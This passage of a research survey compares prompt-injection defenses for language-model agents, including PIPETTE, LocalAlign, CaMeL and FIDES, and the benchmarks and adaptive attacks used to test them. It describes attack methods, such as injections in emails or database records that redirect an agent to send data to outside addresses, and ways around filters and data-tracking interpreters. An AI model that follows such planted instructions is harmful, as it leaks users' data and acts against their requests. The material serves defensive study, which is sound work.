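|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
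| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Injections collected on Qwen | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Injections collected on Llama | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four rows, but only one of those differences is large (19 hijacked cases against 11). The other two are one case and two cases, and in the remaining row PISmith's collection did better by one case. The comparison is also between two different tools, and the study didn't test whether enlarging a single collection weakens the defense. PIPETTE's collection, the largest of all, gave the best defense every time. The study therefore supports the claim that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defense, but it isn't evidence that more attacks do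 harm.

He and colleagues think that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but only in wording. Wen and colleagues, who built RL-Hammer, had reported that it could satisfy a measure of variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE instead tries to measure the trick behind the words. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent. The software compresses these descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies, and another model rates how completely the dictionary explains each new injection. The extra reward is

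r = s · (1 − ES),

where s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it did not, and ES is that rating, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A successful attack that uses a known trick earns almost nothing extra, while one with a new trick earns up to 1. The software rebuilds the dictionary regularly, so a trick stops paying once it is familiar.

The same rating gives the explanation some support. He and colleagues built dictionaries from each tool's attacks and checked how well they explained a separate set of injections. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's dictionary leveled off at a rating of about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has compared the ratings with human judgments, and the separate injections all came from one family of attacks. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from that of size. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated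 attack from the same month, also has diversity of techniques as one of its goals.

Some of the low rates in the table have another cause. Imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama completed from 40 percent to 15, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too. To avoid this, PIPETTE's full training method teaches the agent to check whether a text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores every token y by

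log [ π(y | context, "ignore the injection") / π(y | context, "follow the injection") ],

where π is the agent's own probability and the quoted words stand for a hint that the agent sees only when the software scores the token. Tokens that are likelier under the good hint gain, and the rest lose. This tells the agent where it went wrong, while a single reward at the end of a task cannot.

After training with this method, Qwen completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. An evolutionary search hijacked the original version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in 92.5 percent of the 40 cases and the retrained version in 10 percent.

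PIPETTE collects all its training attacks from the original model in a single pass. By the standard of the earlier work on adversarial images, these attacks are out of date as soon as training starts to change the model. He et al. acknowledge that a single pass cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model. Their results suggest that using varied attacks can make up for some of this limitation, at least against the attackers they tested. Those attackers were two searches with about 250 attempts per case, run by a 4-billion-parameter model without instructions tailored to PIPETTE.

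### LocalAlign and the cost of the inner loop

Why not simply copy the image recipe and optimize new injections at every training step? Gong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, worked out what that would cost. The inner loop would look for an injected text a that makes the attacker's answer likelier than the right one:

max over a of [ log p(y_attacker | x, a) − log p(y_right | x, a) ].

They estimate that training a model with 8 billion parameters, with GCG as the search, would take 31,928 GPU-hours. Ordinary fine-tuning took them 2.5 hours on two GPUs, or 5 GPU-hours. The inner loop would therefore multiply the computation by about 6,400, compared with about eight for the original CIFAR-10 network. (The paper says more than four orders of magnitude, apparently because it compares GPU-hours with the 2.5 hours of running time.) The result might not be worth the money, because GCG's gradients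 seem to help its search so little.

For LocalAlign, Gong and colleagues kept the wording of the injection and made the attacker's goal harder to resist. Suppose the user asks whether a forecast predicts sun, to be answered with true or false, and the right answer is "True". Earlier defenses such as Meta SecAlign might train the model on an injection that asks for an unrelated multiplication with the answer "98". The model can learn to reject that answer because it looks nothing like an answer to the user's question. LocalAlign uses an injection that asks whether the forecast predicts rain, with the answer "False". Because this wrong answer fits the task, the model has to learn to tell the user's question from the injected one.

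A language model writes each of these injections in a single step, so the extra cost is small. Training then gives more weight to the harder examples. For each one, the software computes the margin

m = log π(y_right | x) − log π(y_attacker | x),

which is small when the model finds the two answers almost equally likely. The weight is

β = β₀ · exp( tanh( (μ − m) / σ ) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch of examples. The weight can vary between about 0.37 and 2.7 times its base value β₀, so no single example dominates. Because the margins come from the model in training, the emphasis shifts as the model changes, although the injections stay the same.

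The idea behind the method has only modest support. Gong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between how far the attacker's answer was from the right one and how likely the model was to produce it, so distance accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. The training experiments are more convincing. On InjecAgent, hand-written attacks never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B trained with the full method, but they succeeded 21.5 percent of the time when the researchers used ordinary training examples instead.

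LocalAlign also did well against optimized text. A version of GCG that used imitation delimiters succeeded on 92 percent of examples without a defense, 2.4 percent with Meta SecAlign and 0.5 percent with LocalAlign. The goal was again to make the model print a fixed phrase. Plain GCG never succeeded against either defense, but this is weak evidence that they work, because without a defense it succeeded on only 27 percent of examples, compared with 89 percent for hand-written attacks.

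Two sets of question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and Qasper, were harder to defend. Against LocalAlign on Llama, hand-written attacks succeeded an average of 7.5 percent of the time across the two sets, and hand-written attacks with imitation delimiters succeeded 16 percent of the time. Gong and colleagues then trained an attacker, PISmith, against each defended model. On the same tasks, PISmith succeeded 97 percent of the time against the undefended model, 65 percent against Meta SecAlign and 25.5 percent against LocalAlign. LocalAlign's better examples clearly helped, but an attacker that learned from the finished model still found far more failures than the fixed attacks had. Gong and colleagues suggest replacing their fixed recipe with a generator that adapts to the defender throughout training.

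## Proofs for images and guarantees for agents

A stronger attacker could still overturn the good results of trained defenses such as LocalAlign. By contrast, no later attack can overturn a mathematical proof while its assumptions hold. Researchers have such proofs for image classifiers. For agents, they have guarantees that limit what a hijacked model can do but don't show that it can't be hijacked.

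### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier f into a new classifier g whose answers come with a guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise to every pixel value and runs f on each copy. The answer of g is the class that f picks most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + noise) = c ).

The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one that the votes alone can support. Suppose the top class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class gets at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

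R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

Here distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. R is the certified radius.

Take σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, with the other classes sharing the remaining 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28,

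R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because changing the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap a great deal. The vote therefore cannot change abruptly. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change δ. The top class then keeps a share of

Φ( 1.28 − ‖δ‖ / 0.5 )

of the votes. That is 74 percent at a distance of 0.32 and exactly half at 0.64, where the majority disappears. No classifier that starts with the same share can lose votes faster.

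The proof holds regardless of how f works or what the attacker knows, so masked gradients don't affect it. Athalye and colleagues had broken randomized defenses by averaging over their random choices. Here the average defines the classifier, and the bound already covers an attacker who computes that average.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation, however. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower bound. This left at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius and took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. When the vote is close, the software gives no answer, and an attacker may be able to cause this with a change just inside the certified radius.

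The table shows their ImageNet results from 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the answer is correct and guaranteed not to change when the image is altered by up to the given distance.

| Distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify. The guaranteed distances are also small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each by the usual limit of 8/255 moves the picture a distance of about 12. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one brightness step per value.

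The certificate also applies to only one measure of distance. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it far outside the radius, though a person would hardly notice. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on regions of other shapes, along with several negative results about the method.

Deployed systems remain easy to fool. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures by running projected gradient descent on public image models, then tried them on commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks succeeded between 22 and 100 percent of the time in tests of mistaken identity and of evading filters for explicit images.

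### Why text has no obvious counterpart

A certificate for images relies on two facts: the attacked image is close to a harmless one, and both images should get the same answer. Neither fact carries over to prompt injection, where a planted instruction need not be close to any harmless text.

One could still measure distance by the number of changed words, but a proof that a few changes never alter the agent's behavior would cover many changes that should alter it, such as "Thursday" becoming "Friday" or an invoice gaining a digit. The proof would also leave out most attacks.

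Training has not made models fully resistant to prompt injection either, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenses should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. The alternative is to assume that some attacks on the model will succeed, and to restrict what can happen as a result.

### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two language models. One plans and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools.

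Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the morning's mail and send the summary to Julie. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, has the second model summarize it and sends the result to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the mail in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
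3. The second model writes the summary, which also goes into a variable.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and allows or denies the call. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it.

A stranger's email may contain an instruction to forward the sales figures to an outside address. Even if the email fools the second model, that model can only return a misleading summary, and the program has no step that sends anything to the stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. More persuasive wording does not help the attacker, because the planning model never reads the email.

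The policy covers a different danger, where the plan itself takes the recipient from untrusted text. This happens if the user asks for the figures to be sent to an address mentioned in an email. A suitable policy can block the transfer if the person at that address doesn't have permission to read the figures.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With policies on, none of the 588 attacked runs that finished ended in a hijacking, compared with 5 of 622 with policies off. The attacks were fixed, so the results would be weak evidence of security if the defense were a trained model. For CaMeL, they mainly check that the software works as designed. *AutoDojo* also tried its automated attack on CaMeL, and the success rate stayed below 7 percent on every model, about as low as with fixed attacks.

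CaMeL makes agents less useful. In the banking tests without attacks, agents completed 67 and 71 percent of tasks with the policies off, but only 37.5 percent with the policies on. Garby and colleagues explain that the policies make many tasks impossible. The sample was small, with 16 tasks run three times each.

Planning in advance lowers task completion even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code for tool results it has not seen. Stronger models do this better, but even they cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

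### What CaMeL leaves open

Untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, but it can influence which of the planned steps run. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents effectively determined the action. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies off.

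CaMeL also depends on its interpreter tracking data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in that tracking. Inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make the interpreter treat the text as trusted. The interpreter could also miss information revealed by steps the program skips. Suppose a flag starts as "true" and changes to "false" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the interpreter never marks the flag as secret, although it now reveals that the balance is not low. An attacker cannot write the program, so it is unclear how often this would matter. Still, CaMeL has no theorem that rules out such leaks, and its designers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work.

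Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules come with machine-checked proofs. Attacks on their agent, Randori, succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had authorized the agent to trust that file, no rule about where data comes from can block payment of the false bill without also blocking payment of legitimate ones. Blocking only the false bill would require judging its contents, which brings back the problem of detection.

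CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An injection in the database was an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but included it in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and planned the extra email.

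The remedy was to pass instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction built from tool results. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

### FIDES and the price of strict policies

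FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the agent choose its next step after each tool result instead of writing a complete program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. If the agent combines x and y into z, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

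One policy permits consequential actions, such as payments, only when the decision is based entirely on trusted data. Another permits sending data only to people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

These rules severely limit an ordinary agent, because once it reads a stranger's email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does. The planning model may open a variable, but it can then no longer take some actions. It can also have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question about the contents. A policy may accept that answer, since it gives the attacker control over only one bit.

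Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. By their count, the attack hijacked a plain agent 152 times, FIDES without policies 21 times and FIDES with policies never. The setup partly explains the zero, because they labeled as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing which fields attackers will use.

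The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Plain agent, no policies | Plain agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered much of the performance lost to the policies, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

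The formal guarantee covers direct flows of secret data, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. An injection can still corrupt a summary.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that counting completed tasks is not enough to judge how much a guarantee limits an agent. Many real agents already ask a person before any consequential action, so comparing FIDES with an agent that never asks is unfair. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without human help. FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and a version that also told the planning model about the policies completed 59.1 percent. By this measure, the guarantee makes the agent more independent. But the comparison assumes that people approve every legitimate request and reject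 every attack, although frequent requests tend to make them careless. Like CaMeL's guarantee, this one also depends on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy, so it doesn't cover malicious tool descriptions.

### An output check that held

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested a much simpler rule, written in ordinary code. They put three secrets, including a database access ID, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker was the user, so this was direct prompt injection. Another copy of the model wrote ten attacks per round and used the replies to improve them.

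They compared nine configurations: no defense, security rules in the prompt, an input filter, delimiters, a stated ranking of instructions, security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt, an output filter, all of these defenses together, and all except the output filter. The output filter blocked any reply that contained strings from the system prompt.

The two configurations with the output filter were the only ones that never leaked. The other single defenses leaked all three secrets, or nearly the whole prompt, after between 39 and 277 rounds, though several had looked strong after 25. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations with the filter, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000. The 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.

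The property they checked is unusually simple. If S is the list of secret strings, a reply r passes when

no s in S appears in r.

The defender knows the whole list of passwords in advance, and an honest reply never needs to contain one, so the software does not have to decide what the user meant or who wrote a text. But an input filter has to recognize every possible way of asking for a password. An agent's payment is also hard to check against a list, because the same transfer may be what the user wants or what a thief wants.

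The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Deep and colleagues counted leaks by searching for exact matches, as the filter did, so a reply that got past the filter could hardly count as a leak. They acknowledge that a model could spell out a secret letter by letter or encode it, and that both the filter and the scoring would miss it. They did not report how often the filter blocked harmless replies. The company behind the study sells security testing.

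Their claim that every defense relying on the model broke also needs qualification. The combination without an output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but it never revealed a complete secret, only the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions. Its worst score was 0.10, while revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping credentials out of prompts wherever possible and letting separate software use them, since a model cannot reveal a password it never receives.

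## How defense papers test themselves after the 2025 failures

Most defenses come without a proof that they work, so readers have to judge them by the attacks that failed, and the people who built the defense usually ran those attacks themselves. Researchers on image defenses met this problem first and responded in part by sharing free libraries, such as CleverHans and Foolbox. These let anyone run the standard attacks, although running them well still took skill.

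### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 researchers also had the 2019 checklist, but some who tried to follow it still overestimated their defenses. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defense, so they built one called AutoAttack.

AutoAttack corrects two weaknesses of projected gradient descent. One is its fixed step size, which can make the attack fail if chosen badly. AutoAttack's version starts with very large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

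The usual loss causes trouble too, because it depends on the scale of the logits, as defensive distillation had shown. Croce and Hein found a similar effect in a newer CIFAR-10 model, whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until they divided the logits by a constant. Their new loss does not depend on the scale:

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the right class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and 1, and the right class has the 5. The loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. If a defense multiplies every logit by 100, the loss becomes −100/400, which is still −0.25. It turns positive only when the classifier gets the image wrong.

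AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order:

1. The improved gradient attack with the usual loss.
2. The improved gradient attack with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, an existing attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that gets 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. This gives the worst case for each input, as the checklist recommends.

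Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack. Hand-designed attacks by Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on two defenses. Any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, while a certificate, such as one from randomized smoothing, gives a lower limit.

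*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the tests themselves rather than relying on submitters. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization loop before answering. These three categories correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients from 2018. Standard tests fail on such defenses, so excluding them is part of what made a standard leaderboard test possible.

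AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. The leaderboard's organizers then run further attacks and invite outsiders to attack the model, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model kept 66.58 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56 percent under the strongest known attack. This close match is weaker evidence of AutoAttack's reliability than it seems, because the stronger attack was AutoAttack plus one more method, run by the model's own designers.

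*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues the opposite, that the test is unrealistically strong. It found that simple detectors caught nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the usual limit of 8/255, and concluded that few such attacks would succeed in practice. But AutoAttack was not designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that such detection rates mean little when an attacker tries to evade the detector.

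### Language models that write the attack

AutoAttack automates a fixed procedure, so a person still has to design an attack for an unusual defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do that job. The model gets the paper and code for an image defense and has to produce images that fool the defended classifier. A program can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images. The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 simplified ones from a course on breaking defenses.

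To find 51 real implementations, the team narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that described distinct defenses and linked to code. They got the code from only 46 of these papers to run. Most of the others still failed after a few hours' effort, typically because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. Publishing code was one of the lessons from the image re-tests, but it evidently helps only if someone keeps the code working.

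In March 2025 the best agent broke 21 percent of the real defenses. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that by July, several agents combined broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the real defenses and 79 percent of the simplified ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the simplified ones, 75 percent, but only 13 percent of the real ones. These models are more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. They are already evidence against the 2020 claim that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

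Language models now design attacks on text as well. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved attack algorithms by trial and error, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing white-box methods on jailbreak and prompt injection benchmarks. The agents did not invent a new kind of method. *Claudini* proposes attacks of this sort as a minimum test for any new defense, as AutoAttack is for images. But AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat, while an agent-designed attack depends on which model designs it and how long that model runs, so two groups could test the same defense and reach different conclusions.

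### Five self-tests from 2026

Five papers from 2026 give some idea of how researchers now test prompt injection defenses. They are not a survey of the field, and because all five include an adaptive attack, they cannot show how common such attacks have become. The papers follow one lesson from image defenses, to attack the finished defense, better than they follow another, to continue the attack until more effort stops helping.

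Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, published in November, propose a filter for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. MINE cuts a document into short passages and keeps those that fit both the user's question and each other. It chooses them by maximizing

−½ · log(1 − s²) − α · V,

where s measures how similar the selected passages are, on average, to the question, V measures how much they differ among themselves, and α is a constant. An injection about an unrelated subject should score badly and drop out.

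With MINE defending Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, five fixed attacks succeeded an average of 0.55 percent of the time with short documents and 0.43 percent with documents of about 4,000 words. Phan and colleagues then designed an attack that relies on knowing the algorithm and all its settings. It hides the instruction inside text on the document's own subject, so MINE must keep or discard both together, and places one such passage near each end of the document. The success rate rose to 4.76 percent with short documents and 23.20 percent with long ones. MINE keeps 40 passages from a long document and only five from a short one, which may explain part of the difference.

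The attack targets the assumption MINE depends on, as a good adaptive attack should. But Phan and colleagues tried it on only one model, did not say how many attempts went into it and did not link to their code. A longer search might well push the success rate above 23.20 percent. They also tested MINE on agents, where the average attack success rates were 0.12 and 2.06 percent, but those tests used only fixed attacks.

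The budget is much clearer in a paper from May, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Just before a model begins to answer, its prompt ends with a few marker tokens, usually about six, that are the same with or without an injection. Activation consistency training makes the model's internal state at those tokens the same in both cases. It minimizes

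Σ over layers ℓ and shared tokens t of ‖h(injected)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where h is the internal state of the model in training and h₀ is that of a frozen copy of the original. Shah and colleagues compared this with output training, which teaches the model to give the same answer to both prompts.

They used reinforcement learning, with a method based on AutoInject, to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker made about 19,200 attempts over 1,200 training steps, then wrote eight injections for each of 108 new examples. An example counted as broken if any of the eight worked. As in many earlier tests, the goal was to make the model print a fixed word. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

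| Model | Activation training, fixed attacks | Activation training, adaptive | Output training, fixed attacks | Output training, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |

Both defenses look excellent on Gemma under fixed attacks and fail almost completely under adaptive ones. Part of the rise in attack success comes from how attempts are counted, since the fixed-attack figures are averages over single attempts, while the adaptive attacker gets eight tries. On GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking of the two defenses also reverses under adaptive attacks, so anyone choosing between them based on fixed attacks would have picked the weaker one.

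The GPT-OSS-20B row also has a warning sign: against activation training, the best of eight adaptive injections succeeded 37.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than an average fixed attack. A real attacker would use the fixed attacks, so 37.0 percent is too low an estimate of the risk, and the trained attacker must have been weak on this model. Shah and colleagues had set the length of the attacker's training by watching when attackers stopped improving against undefended models, and a defended model may take longer to break. They write that they are releasing the attack tools along with the defenses, so others can check the results.

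RETA, a defense by He and colleagues, trains an agent to reason at each step about whether its next action serves the user's request. They tested it with the same six adaptive attacks they had used to measure how much such attacks raise success rates against older defenses. No attack succeeded in 10 percent or more of the 40 test cases. The average success rate across the six attacks was 2.92 percent on one model and 3.75 percent on the other, or seven and nine successes in 240 tests.

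Those averages do not show how often an attacker would succeed by picking the best of the six attacks for each case. If no two attacks succeeded on the same case, that rate would be 17.5 percent on one model and 22.5 percent on the other. The six attacks were also general-purpose searches, and at least one had been fairly weak even against an undefended model. An attack designed to mislead RETA's reasoning would be a harder test.

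The most damaging result came from *Beyond Pattern Matching*, in which Munirathinam (2026), an independent researcher, describes a set of detectors called prompt-shield. One detector borrows a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It looks for text that matches known attacks even when some words have been replaced by synonyms. It had caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none when Munirathinam wrote attacks using knowledge of its synonym table. The code is public, with scripts that reproduce the results.

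Munirathinam also attacked a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. The detector ignores short texts by design, so short attacks reduced its detection rate from 100 percent to zero. The full set of detectors caught all 20 of these attacks, which Munirathinam takes as partial support for combining different methods. But the attacks were adapted only to the style detector, and earlier work on image defenses showed that tests should attack the complete defense. Twenty texts are also too few to conclude much about an attacker who targets the whole set.

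*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports how many queries were used to attack defenses written into the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the injections without access to the defense's wording. Against the best single defense for GPT-4.1-mini itself, it found a version that always worked within 50 queries. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it found no version that worked in 900 queries. The second result is limited evidence of security, because Kurakin and colleagues' results show how easily a weak attacker can make a strong target look secure.

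Another run against GPT-4.1-mini shows that small samples can mislead. The best injection worked in three of five trials during the search, then in all 120 tests on new tasks.

### Shared platforms and withheld attackers

The closest counterpart to RobustBench is PIArena, a platform with public code. Geng and colleagues gave its attacks, defenses and datasets common interfaces, so researchers can run any attack on any defense without rewriting either. In their tests, defenses that did well on some tasks often failed on others.

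PIArena also has its own adaptive attack, in which a language model rewrites the injection using ten strategies, such as disguising it as an author's note or a system update. If none works, the attack makes the injection subtler if the defense detected it, or more forceful if the target model did not follow it. The attack adjusts to each defense, but nobody redesigns it for a new one, so surviving it is at most a minimum test, like surviving AutoAttack. It may also be a weak test, since the model that writes the injections has only four billion parameters.

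Some cases will remain difficult however good the attack software becomes. If a user asks a question and a planted passage states a false answer, the attacker's task and the user's task are the same. Geng and colleagues point out that this attack is disinformation, and that many defenses have no second task to separate from the user's.

Kurakin and colleagues call another tool, Prompt Siren from Meta's research group, the only open-source adaptive attacker that others can rerun when a new model appears. That seems too strong, since PIArena's attack is also public. When Kurakin and colleagues tested Prompt Siren, it rarely succeeded, even against the previous generation of models. They write that most groups do not share their code or trained attackers for fear of misuse, and they consider this fear legitimate. The best-known attacker that has not been shared is GPT-Red, which OpenAI never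 meant to release.

There are good reasons to withhold a system that finds new prompt injections. It would work for criminals as well as researchers, and the targets are products that can read people's mail and spend their money. Publishing attacks on image classifiers was less worrying because few people stood to gain from making a research model mislabel an image.

But withholding the attacker prevents outsiders from checking results, such as OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, and from running the same attack on the next model. It also leaves academic groups to test their defenses with weaker tools. Shah and colleagues published their attackers because stronger attacks were already public and theirs did not seem to transfer easily to other companies' leading models.

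A compromise is to publish the method and keep the trained attacker private. This gives less protection than developers might hope, because a published method can be enough to build a working attack. Yin and colleagues used an existing training algorithm to break two versions of GPT-5.6. Publishing only the method also helps other researchers less than they might expect. Shah and colleagues had trouble reproducing the gibberish injections reported for AutoInject, and ended up giving their attacker 16 hand-written examples to learn from.

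Public code is not always enough to reproduce results on a commercial model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* describes an attack that always worked on GPT-4.1-mini. The same attack later stopped working on that model, and in some later tests the model no longer followed injections even without a defense. The cause is unknown, though a change by the provider is one possibility. By contrast, an image classifier downloaded in 2018 still gives the same answers today.

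### What authors gain by testing harder

Few people have much reason to re-test a single defense. Carlini and colleagues write in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically don't regard breaking one defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break many at once. RobustML, a website that preceded RobustBench, relied on volunteers to submit attacks on published defenses, but according to Croce and colleagues, they submitted attacks too rarely to keep the site up to date. A new defense may therefore go years without an outside test, and until it gets one, its reputation depends on the tests in its own paper.

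Authors who rigorously test their own defenses put themselves at a disadvantage. Shah and colleagues could have reported only a success rate of 0.7 percent on Qwen3-8B, but they also reported 59.3 percent. A competing defense with only a static test would look far better by comparison without being any safer.

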